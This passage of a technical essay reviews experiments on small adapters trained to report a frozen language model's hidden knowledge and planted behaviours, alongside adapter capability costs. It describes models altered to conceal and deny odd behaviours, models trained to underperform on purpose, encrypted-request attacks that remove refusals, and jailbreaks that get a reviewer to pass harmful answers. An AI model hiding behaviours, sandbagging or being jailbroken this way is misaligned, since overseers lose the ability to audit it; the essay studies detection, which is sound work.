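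The researchers invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of object. A character choosing a washing machine might strongly dislike noise and care only a little about price. Five hidden weights between −100 and 100 determine each character's choices. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters in all layers of Qwen3 models to choose between two objects as the character would. The training examples never included the weights or a request to describe them.

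Afterwards, they estimated the weights the model was using from its choices, and in separate conversations asked it to report those weights. They call a model faithful if its reports match the weights behind its choices, even if those choices don't match the character's true preferences.

Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, and the weights behind their choices correlated at about 0.9 with the true weights. Only the 32B model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences, and those signs appeared late.

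| Qwen3-32B after tuning | Choices match true preferences | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Training step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The 4B and 8B models ended with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

The difference seems to depend on where the adapter stores the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter's layers one after another, the step-3,000 version responded five to six layers earlier (out of 64) than the step-1,000 version. They suspect that the frozen model already has a mechanism for putting such information into words, which can use the preferences only if they arrive early enough.

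One test used Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and didn't report faithfully when all of them were trained. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful. Training only later layers gave reports that were unrelated to its choices or negatively correlated with them, so the improvement didn't come from training fewer weights. In Gemma 4 31B, a faithful adapter showed the same shift toward early layers, but without the delay during training.

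The preferences are in the adapter, and the frozen later layers describe them as the model's own. This is encouraging for a model that describes its own learned preferences, but closer to a warning for a reporter. If labels from fooled observers trained a reporter's early layers to write "the diamond is safe" into the activations, the frozen later layers could express that just as fluently. A probe at layer 20 would give the same answer as the reporter, because it would be reading what the adapter had written.

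Developers can test for this by processing the scenario with the adapter off, saving the internal states at layer 20, and substituting them into a run with the adapter on. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on any changes the adapter made in earlier layers. A changed answer is harder to interpret, since the adapter may only have made the base model's own information easier to read. A probe trained on the saved states can show whether that information was already there without the adapter. Developers can also avoid most of the problem by keeping the adapter off while the model reads the scenario, or by training only late layers.

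### Comparing the causes of a choice and a report

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They reasoned that if a report is grounded in the process it describes, the same weights should produce both the choice and the report.

They froze the step-1,000 and step-3,000 versions of the 32B model and trained a small rank-2 adapter on top of each for one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later version reported faithfully. For every adapter, they estimated how much each row of its weight matrices contributed to choices and to reports. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity of these two lists of contributions. It equals 1 if the same rows matter in the same proportions and is about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

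The average was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In faithful models, the weights that mattered most for choices and for reports were both in layer 38. In unfaithful models, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49.

In an intervention that supported this, the researchers switched on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task they recovered. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share.

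Attribution similarity is a weak test of a single reporter, though. The faithful scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful adapter one standard deviation below average scored the same as the average unfaithful one. All the faithful adapters used the later version of the model and all the unfaithful ones used the earlier version, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the versions. Within the earlier version, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across 100 characters was only 0.20, with an interval that barely excluded zero.

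A dedicated reporter would need a modified version of the test. The reporter is off while the base model makes its prediction, so there are no shared adapter weights to compare. Developers would instead have to compare which parts of the frozen network matter for the prediction and which matter for the report. The main advantage is that they could do this for scenarios nobody can label. But a high score wouldn't prove that the reporter is honest. Suppose the base model predicts a guard's words by working out what the guard believes. A reporter that uses the same parts of the network would score high and still report the guard's mistaken belief.

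### What a small size rules out

A small enough adapter can't have stored most of its answers. Suppose an 8,000-bit reporter correctly answers 99% of 100,000 yes-or-no questions, with the two answers equally common and in no predictable order. That accuracy requires about 92,000 bits of information about the answers. The reporter can supply at most 8,000, so at least 84,000 must come from the scenarios or the frozen network. This argument only works if the reporter is very short or there are a great many labels, because an ordinary rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B could probably store all 100,000 answers.

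Limiting an adapter's size does much less to prevent fresh inference from the text. A rule about ladders takes very few bits, and an adapter can get the frozen network to do the reasoning. The 4,358-bit program that brought an open base model to 72% on school math problems didn't contain the answers, and the model had presumably not worked them out before it received the problems. A reporter of that size could get the base model to reason about the footage as an ordinary reader would.

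Overwriting doesn't require many weights either. In one of Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deletes a user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It normally never chose to delete the photographs, but it did in 80% of trials when Ferrara added the pain direction. The pain direction is a single vector, and a rank-1 update can also write along a single direction.

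| How the adapter gets its answer | Does a small size prevent it? | Useful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stores answers | Largely, if there are far more labels than it can hold | New scenarios, planted facts, random labels |
| Works them out from the text | No | A text-only model, identical text with different states, copies that differ in one fact |
| Writes its own content into early states | No | Substituting the unadapted states, training only late layers |

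Even an adapter that passes these tests might be relying on what the base model has learned about people's beliefs. If two copies of the model learned different facts about a lock from ordinary documents, they would probably also learn that people believe different things about it, so a human simulator's answers would differ between the copies, as a direct translator's would. Developers could distinguish the two by training the copies on stories in which every character believes the same thing about the lock and only the narrator reveals how it really works. A direct translator's answers should then differ between the copies, while a human simulator's should stay the same.

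## What trained reporter adapters have achieved

No published experiment seems to have frozen a true base model, added a reporter adapter and penalized the adapter's size. The closest experiments train a probe or an adapter to bring out a language model's latent knowledge. How far their results carry over to the proposal depends on whether the model that the probe or adapter reports on stayed unchanged, whether the researchers varied or penalized the reporter's size, whether the reports stayed accurate on kinds of case that the training data left out, and whether a reader could have guessed the answers from the text.

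| Work | Frozen model | Trained part | Training labels | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Models that err when "Bob" is in the prompt | Linear probe | Known answers | Harder questions |
| *Split Personality Training* | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, altered to exploit and deny invented biases | LoRA | Reviews by a stronger model | The invented biases |
| Shenoy and colleagues | Altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | LoRA, rank 16 | Descriptions of about 600 planted behaviours | Altered models from other projects |
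| *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* | Altered copies of Qwen3-14B | LoRA, rank 64, first 31 of 40 layers | No descriptions, only a direction in the model's own states | Eight altered models, each with its own adapter |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants | LoRA, rank 8, and a linear head | Agreement among sampled answers, then correctness | Other question sets |

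### Probes on models with a planted error

Mallen and colleagues built 12 datasets for their "quirky" models, which answer correctly unless the name "Bob" is in the prompt. Their best probe used contrast pairs, which are the model's internal states for the same question with each of two opposite answers. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

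The probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. For example, if an untruthful prompt lowered AUROC from 1.0 to 0.5, the probe would raise it to about 0.95, or 0.88 on the harder questions.

This remains one of the more encouraging results for the proposal. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and can't do arithmetic or look up a fact by itself, so the frozen model must have done most of the computation behind a correct answer. But the planted error makes the task easier than the SmartVault in one respect. The models had learned two ways to answer, and a visible word determined which one they used, whereas nothing in the vault's footage marks the cases in which a person would be fooled.

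Mallen and colleagues also flagged untruthful answers by looking for unusual internal states, with an AUROC of 0.95. But Johnston later tested detectors of this type and found none that worked on every model and task.

### Reviewing a single answer

A probe gives a score for one fixed question, while *Split Personality Training* produces a written review. Its main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to show dozens of odd behaviors, under the invented premise that its reward model, the network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, gave them higher scores. For example, the altered model mentions countries' populations where they are irrelevant and asks German speakers for tips. The researchers had also trained it to deny these behaviors, and it never admitted to them without the adapter.

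The training labels came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wrote tasks, each with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, for example by telling the model to be kind when reviewing a user's essay. The target model answered under one of the two sets. Claude saw which set had been used and wrote a review of the answer that ended in a pass or fail.

This design addresses a worry very close to ARC's. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the easiest thing for the adapter to learn would be to predict that person. ARC's skilled vault operator also gives the labeller hidden information, and both methods cover only the misbehaviour that someone knew how to produce.

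The test used equal numbers of clean answers and answers that exploited an invented bias.

| Reviewer | Adapter while reading the answer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Llama, no adapter | None | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | None | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | On | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Adapter trained on altered Llama's answers | On | 96.3% | 4.4% |
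| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | Off | 78.0% | 8.5% |
| Adapter trained on altered Llama's answers | Off | 96.6% | 22.0% |

These are the best results from two to four wordings of the review prompt, with one training run for each version of the adapter. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, about five out of six flags would be wrong if only 1% of a model's answers were biased.

Ordinary Llama had never learned the invented biases, so it had only the text to go on when it caught 46.1% of the biased answers. The other half of the adapter's success seems to depend on something that only the altered model had learned. But ordinary Llama also had no training as a reviewer, and that training alone might have raised its score. A fairer comparison would have trained the same adapter on ordinary Llama and then shown it the altered model's answers.

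The adapter's correct reviews may draw only on the model's general knowledge of the biases, and not on the states behind the particular answer under review. The altered model has learned which oddities its reward model supposedly likes, so it could presumably recognize one in text that any model wrote. Either source of evidence would satisfy an auditor, but the owner of the vault needs evidence from the states themselves, because the question is what the predictor worked out about one night.

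The researchers tried to separate evidence in the text from evidence in the model's states. They trained an adapter on Gemma 3 12B, then swapped the instructions shown with each answer, so that answers written under neutral instructions appeared with biased ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they trained and tested the Gemma adapter on answers from a Qwen model, the same swap reduced accuracy by 4.5 points. Gemma hadn't written those answers, so this loss had to come from clues in the text. The researchers attribute the remaining 4.7 points to Gemma's access to its own reasoning. They describe the split as approximate, and it assumes that the clues are equally strong in both models' answers, which may not be true.

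Reports generalized fairly well to new kinds of misbehaviour. The adapter trained on the altered model's answers had no training examples of reward hacking or three related topics, but its overall accuracy was 96.0%, the same as the other version's. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on topics in the training data and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for a linear probe.

The exception was made-up statistics, which the adapter detected very badly unless its training had included them. The paper's explanation is that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, even an honest reporter has no representation of the falsehood to report.

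The adapter also sometimes described the bias accurately in its review but argued that it was legitimate in this case and gave a pass. An automated attacker could get the reviewer to pass harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about being jailbroken to the review prompt stopped the attacker for 50 attempts on a Qwen model but made no difference on Gemma.

### Describing a learned behaviour

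Shenoy and colleagues wanted a model to describe its own habits when asked a general question, such as whether it behaves unusually. They trained their shared adapter on hundreds of altered copies of the model, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained the adapter on pairs of reports, one accurate and one wrong, to discourage invented answers.

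The adapter's most demanding tests used models that other projects had designed, or that the team had built by someone else's method.

| Altered models | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide one of 14 behaviours | An investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests | 57.8% success within five guesses | Not given |
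| The altered Llama with invented biases | Named 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claimed underperformance | 15.8% on models without this behaviour |

The first of these results is a real but modest improvement, and the agent had ten guesses per model. In the encryption test, the adapter described the attack's effect, which is that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, but never mentioned the encryption. On the altered Llama, it never stated that the aim of the behaviours was to get high scores from the reward model.

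The underperformance result is the weakest. The adapter's output usually described a model that fails on some subject unless the user gives a password, which fits the adapter's training examples but not the two models tested. Those models might also share some unrelated feature with the training examples, and the researchers had no well-behaved model of the same size as a control.

The adapter couldn't have read any of these answers in the text, because the questions are general and there is no earlier conversation. It can, however, guess a behaviour it saw often in training. Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of false reports of this kind, especially on the unaltered Llama. In one example from the encryption test, the first of the adapter's five guesses was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which is a false claim it often makes, and the second was the correct description.

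*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* looked more closely at these false reports and proposed an alternative, an adapter called SAR that is specific to one altered model and needs the data used to alter it. The researchers run the frozen model on up to 500 of those training examples and the same number of ordinary prompts, average its internal states for each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction that should represent the behaviour. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model so that its states while answering point partly along this direction. Other terms in the loss keep the answers in coherent English. Without them, a model that has learned to switch to French would answer in French.

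The adapter is trained without labels describing the behaviour, so it can't copy a labeller's mistakes. That would be attractive for the vault, but the method needs examples in which the behaviour is active, and the owner has none of tampering that nobody has noticed.

The researchers compared the two kinds of adapter on eight altered copies of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control with no hidden behaviour. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of its five answers named the target. SAR's average hit rate was 0.66, against 0.39 for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. SAR described a wrong behaviour in 29% of its answers, compared with 59% for the other adapter.

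The older adapter tended to either succeed or fail completely. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases and 0.00 on one that switches to French, where at least 99% of its answers confidently described something else. The control model was trained only on ordinary human-written replies, so the behavior to report was its harmless habit of giving thorough answers. Without any adapter, the model named this habit for 55% of questions. SAR raised the figure to 72%, while the older adapter lowered it to 36% and mostly invented quirks.

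The way the researchers planted the behaviour also mattered. When they planted the French phrases with a larger adapter that skipped the last ten layers, the older reporter's hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Restoring those layers gave 0.04, so their absence wasn't the cause. Returning to the rank and scaling that Shenoy and colleagues had used for their own training copies raised the hit rate. Their reporter may therefore have learned to recognize traces of a particular fine-tuning method as well as the behaviour itself.

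SAR uses the altered model's training data, so its reports might only describe that data. To test this, the researchers trained separate SAR adapters, all with the same data, on snapshots of the French-switching model taken as it learned the habit. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the habit and rose above 0.50 once it had. When they replaced the behaviour direction with a random one, none of the 500 answers gave a correct report in clear English. These results are good evidence that SAR's reports depend on the state of the frozen model.

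The paper also argues that SAR reports broad habits its data don't spell out. One model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and an automated judge found that 420 of 500 SAR reports described a general tendency to say false things. Human or other independent raters are stricter in such cases, and here they upheld only about 30% of the reports the judge had called broad. SAR also did poorly on a model trained to name former German cities, with a hit rate of 0.13. Like the older adapter, SAR often named a behaviour correctly but made up the condition that triggers it.

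The same paper tried *Split Personality Training* on the French-switching model, using that method's public training data for Qwen3-14B. For 44 of 100 questions, either the model's answer or the adapter's review counted as a match, but none of these matches mentioned French. Typical reviews said the model behaves differently from topic to topic, which is vague enough to fit almost any hidden behaviour. When the researchers also required a mention of French, SAR's hits fell only from 90 to 85.

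The comparison isn't fair, as the paper acknowledges. *Split Personality Training* teaches an adapter to judge whether an answer is bad, and an English reply to an English question contains nothing French for it to review. The comparison is more useful as a warning about scoring, because a lenient judge gave a reporter credit for 44 answers from which an auditor would have learned almost nothing.

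### Predicting whether an answer will be right

The adapter and head from Ni and colleagues only estimate how likely the frozen model is to answer a factual question correctly. First, the researchers sample 20 answers to each of more than 560,000 questions and train the adapter to predict how many agree with the model's most likely answer. This step doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Then they adjust the adapter using as few as 1,000 questions whose correct answers they know.

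The AUROC scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Question sets used in training | New question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 20 answers, no adapter | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Adapter, agreement labels only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Adapter, 1,000 correctness labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Adapter, agreement and then 1,000 correctness labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Adapter, agreement and then all correctness labels | 0.865 | 0.858 |

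Most of the benefit came from combining a huge number of free labels with a few expensive ones. When compared on one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the adapter trained with 1,000 correctness labels still gave higher confidence to the wrong one about 16% of the time. Its stated confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points.

On the training question sets, the improvement was smaller for Llama 3 8B, from 0.774 with sampling alone to 0.795. The researchers kept the version of each adapter that scored best on those test questions, so the adapters' scores are probably a little too high.

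The new question sets resemble the training sets, and most of both come from Wikipedia. Multiple-choice exam questions were a harder test. On these, the adapter trained in both stages beat one trained only on correctness labels, even when each had used all 560,000 correctness labels. Labels taken from the model's own behaviour therefore seem to have taught the adapter something that carries over better than what it learned from correctness labels.

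Agreement labels should favour a direct translator, which reads the model, over a human simulator, which imitates a human reader. A person who reads a question can guess whether it looks hard, but can't know whether this particular model will give the same answer 20 times. However, the labels measure confidence, not truth. If the SmartVault's predictor consistently made the same mistake, its answers would agree perfectly.

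It is unclear how much of the score comes from the question's wording. A question about an obscure village is hard for nearly every model, and an adapter could learn that from the text. The natural check would be to test whether an adapter on a different model could predict the first model's mistakes equally well, but Ni and colleagues didn't do this.

### Small reporters work, but late ones do worse

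None of these projects penalized the size of its adapter, but Shenoy and colleagues varied it on Qwen3-14B, from rank 16 in every layer down to one fixed vector added to the states at layer 20. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 68.9% of the largest adapter's score. The fixed vector alone raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

The vector is the same for every altered model and every question, so the descriptions of individual behaviours must come from the frozen model. Shenoy and colleagues found direct signs of this in a model that had learned to add safety warnings to its sentences. They converted its internal states into the words those states favoured. Even without the adapter, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers, but they faded before the output. With a rank-1 adapter at layer 20, they lasted to the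 final layer.

This is probably the most encouraging result in the group for the proposal, because it shows that a very small reporter can report the answer when the frozen model already represents it in a form close to words. A strong size penalty would still make the reporter worse, since the rank-1 version lost nearly a third of the full adapter's performance.

The safest designs leave most of the frozen model's original states unchanged, but they usually did worse in these experiments. Single-layer adapters performed better in the middle layers than in the early ones, then worse in later layers, perhaps because a late change leaves too few layers to turn it into words. Keeping the *Split Personality Training* adapter off while the model reads the answer lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. Ni and colleagues' linear head did worse alone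 than with an adapter.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report their own internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron. Ordinary training gave accurate reports, but when the researchers overwrote the quantity during a run, the reports often didn't reflect the new value. When the adapter was turned off for the text being reported on, the reports stayed accurate on ordinary text but were no better than chance on overwritten values. The adapter had learned to estimate the quantity from other evidence.

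Training on overwritten values fixed most of this, but the adapter was active throughout. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model can't report some of its natural signals unless training changes how it computes them. A neuron's activation is a more unusual thing to ask about than a diamond's location, and the frozen model is unlikely to pass it on to later layers. Still, *Split Personality Training*, Shenoy and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues didn't overwrite states in this way, so some of their accuracy could come from similar estimates.

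The case for keeping the reported-on weights frozen is much stronger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* trained the SAR adapter jointly with the weights that held the planted behaviour. The rate of correct reports fell to 7% of its usual value because the behaviour itself deteriorated as the reporter learned, which is the problem freezing is supposed to prevent.

### Finished assistants and planted behaviours

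All four adapter projects froze finished assistants. This may have helped because an assistant has already been trained to answer questions about itself and review text on request. An adapter on a base model would have to teach some of this and might need to be larger. But using assistants may also have hurt, because they tend to answer questions about themselves with stock phrases about being helpful and harmless, a habit that SAR's design partly aims to overcome. Nobody has run the same reporter training on a base model and its assistant version to find out which effect is bigger.

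The labels are a more serious difference, because the researchers could check the cases they cared about. They had planted the behaviours, encouraged the bad answers or taken correct answers from public question sets.

A planted behaviour is also a recent change to a familiar model, which may make it easier to report. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that models had learned to hide, one of which was praising everything that Anthropic's researchers show them. When the team added the behaviours after training the reporter, the reporter described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were in the original model throughout the reporter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, still above the 0% without an adapter. A base model's knowledge of the world is in the original model from the start, so the lower rates are probably more relevant.

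*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* studies changes that the researchers did not plant themselves. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave 1,523 harmful requests to each model and to the model it was fine-tuned from, and had another model score how far each response complied. From these scores, they labelled whether fine-tuning had made each model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or hacking. Adapters trained on these labels generalized to new models and new categories.

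An adapter that received the fine-tuning's effect on each layer as a separate input generally did better than an ordinary LoRA reporter, which receives only the layer's input. This suggests that a reporter's performance can depend on direct access to the relevant states as well as on its size. Tracing how the adapted models reached their verdicts showed that the original weights of the late MLPs contributed most. Much of the computation behind the verdicts therefore happened in the frozen network, where a penalty on the adapter wouldn't apply.

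## What confining post-training costs in capability

The adapter projects described so far did not change the assistant's own training. If developers instead freeze a base model and put all post-training into an adapter, the adapter has to hold everything the assistant learns from then on. That may include how to follow instructions, reason at length and finish long tasks with tools, as well as some new facts. The loss in capability varies a lot. Adapters have matched full fine-tuning on moderate amounts of instruction data and in reinforcement learning on mathematics, but they did clearly worse in several experiments on long procedures.

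### Instruction and reasoning data

Thinking Machines ran the most thorough comparison for *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The datasets were Tulu 3, which teaches instruction following, and OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. Each model was trained on the data once, and the researchers measured how well it predicted the text.

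They also searched for the best learning rate in every setting, and LoRA's was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A comparison that uses one rate for both will therefore make at least one look worse than it is.

With well-chosen learning rates, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning learned almost equally fast. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because they had run out of capacity. They kept learning after that, but each further step helped less.

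We can roughly estimate when this might happen. Thinking Machines estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes about one bit per token. By the earlier estimate, a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B can hold 84 to 143 million bits, so it could memorize a dataset of around a hundred million tokens. The real limit could be higher, because learning a dataset's general patterns should take less capacity than memorizing it, or lower, because an adapter needs many passes over the data to fill its capacity.

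LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, where the model processes many examples before each update. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with batch size, and a higher rank didn't help, probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may matter mainly to developers who want large batches for speed.

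The disadvantage of attention-only adapters, mentioned earlier, appeared even with little data, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further benefit.

### Reinforcement learning needs very little room

Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. A rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise. On harder problems with the base version of Qwen3 8B, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Models trained either way began to backtrack and check their own work.

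The researchers had expected this from counting the bits of information each kind of training provides. In supervised training, every token of an example answer gives the model some information about what the trainers want. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, and the only outside information it gets is the score. If the score is pass or fail, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, even if it is thousands of tokens long.

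One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could provide at most

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. By the earlier estimates, these provided 5.3 million bits of information, roughly what one rank-1 adapter can hold. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the model's results.

This is an upper limit on what the model learns, and it applies only to methods that learn from the score alone. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing.

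*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA to find the smallest update that would still work. As mentioned earlier, TinyLoRA trains only a few coefficients and can share them across layers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) by reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%.

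They then trained on harder problems and averaged the accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Numbers trained (3B model / 7B model) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| 16 / 13 | 37.1% | 50.1% |
| 504 / 392 | 46.1% | 54.4% |
| 129,024 / 100,352 | 46.9% | 54.6% |
| All | 48.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters on the larger model produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 on the smaller model produced less than a third. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters in absolute terms to come close to full fine-tuning.

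Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. On the grade-school problems, it reached only 83% with updates of 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that an example solution doesn't show which of its features make it correct, so supervised training also uses capacity to fit wording and other incidental details. In reinforcement learning, those details vary between attempts, so their effects on the update mostly cancel out, while the effects of features that earn reward add up.

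The result with 13 trained numbers has several caveats. The starting score of 76% seems to depend on the test setup, because the breakdown of the six-test average gives the same untrained model 88.2% on the grade-school problems, and training 13 numbers raises that only to 91.8%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues also tested only mathematics. They suggest that the models already had the knowledge and had to change only their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

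*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared over 12 kinds of adapter in reinforcement learning. Freezing half of an adapter's weights did little harm, but the most extreme reductions in trainable weights severely limited what the model could learn.

Reinforcement learning through an adapter can also fail badly with unsuitable training settings. *Structure Over Scale* also trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics. Accuracy was 79% with a rank-1 adapter and 77% with full fine-tuning, a difference well within the variation between runs. But it fell to 5% at rank 128, where Thinking Machines had seen no collapse with the same base model. *Structure Over Scale* used one learning rate for every rank, and attributes the difference between its result and Thinking Machines' to the whole combination of training settings. The proposal would prefer low ranks, which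 were safer in this experiment.

Its other results are less reassuring. On logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%, though each was run only once. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 4% on the hard mathematics with every adapter tried. That may have little to do with adapters, because a model that almost never solves a problem gets almost no information from its training scores.

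### Long procedures and work with tools

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failures in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They drew flowcharts for three customer-service jobs and had a stronger model write thousands of conversations that followed them. They then trained smaller assistants on the conversations alone, so the assistants had to work out the procedure from examples. Each assistant served 200 simulated customers, and a judge model scored how well the assistant followed the procedure on a scale from 1 to 5.

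| Job | Model | Best adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for video calls, 14 steps | Qwen3-8B | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Travel booking, 14 steps | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.54 | 4.11 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | Qwen3-8B | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, more than 95% of the adapters' conversations reached some kind of ending, but the adapters often skipped decision points or finished without information they needed. A second judge model gave the adapters better scores than the first did, but still rated full fine-tuning higher on all three jobs.

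The rank-32 adapter for travel booking predicted the text of new conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model (a loss of 0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well. The supervised experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* measured only loss, so equal loss there doesn't guarantee that an assistant trained through an adapter would behave as well as a fully fine-tuned one.

Dennis and colleagues attribute the failure to the high rank of the full fine-tuning update. In the travel model, the update had an average effective rank of 888 per matrix, and the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% of its squared size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because full fine-tuning may spread a change over more directions than it needs. On a simpler task, the penalty that Kim and colleagues used removed almost all of this spreading.

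The training settings could explain part of the result too. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for all adapters and set the scaling constant α to twice the rank, so higher-rank adapters took larger steps. At rank 128, the first steps were about eight times as large as they would have been under Thinking Machines' convention of fixing α at 32. That may be why the travel score dropped from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128. But the rank-16 adapter still scored only 2.50, even though its α matched that convention and its learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, as *LoRA Without Regret* recommends.

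Full fine-tuning also tends to do better in other work on agents, which are models that act over many steps. *TimeWarp* (2026) trained agents to use websites and found that LoRA did significantly worse at every rank tried, partly because the LoRA agents tended to stop early with a wrong result. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for long reasoning, found a smaller difference. Full fine-tuning beat adapters of rank 64 and 128 by 1.1 to 3.7 percentage points on two benchmarks. The gap was always narrower at rank 128, but it was no smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model than for an 8-billion-parameter one.

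An adapter can still learn a good deal of long-horizon tool use. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained a tool-using agent entirely through a rank-32 adapter. The original model solved the tasks too rarely for pass-or-fail rewards to teach it anything, so the researchers first trained the adapter on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning with partial credit, and the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.51.

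This order of training makes it hard to keep the assistant's adapter tiny. Reinforcement learning may need only a few thousand bits, but it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and the supervised training that gets the model to that point needs many more.

### New facts and forgetting

For a while, the standard summary of LoRA was the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They found that LoRA preserved more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did, partly because it learned less of the new material. *LoRA Without Regret* revised the claim that LoRA learns less, because adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning when they had enough capacity and a suitable learning rate.

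Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, revised the second half. They took facts about 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, such as which road is nearest to a shop, and replaced all the names with codes so that the model couldn't already know the answers. They trained QLoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers, then asked about the same facts in different words. QLoRA stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. To measure forgetting, they tested coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge and reasoning.

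| Training | New facts answered correctly | Share of general performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

The figures are averages over five runs, each measured when accuracy on the new facts was closest to 95%. The higher-rank adapters learned more facts than full fine-tuning but forgot far more of everything else. Ordinary LoRA on a smaller model showed the same trend with rank, so the lower precision doesn't explain the trend. The comparison with full fine-tuning is less certain because the training settings also differed.

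When Zheng and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, adapters and full fine-tuning scored within 0.6 points of each other, and both caused little forgetting. The researchers suggest that the model already had most of the relevant skills from text prediction, whereas it had to learn the links between coded places from scratch.

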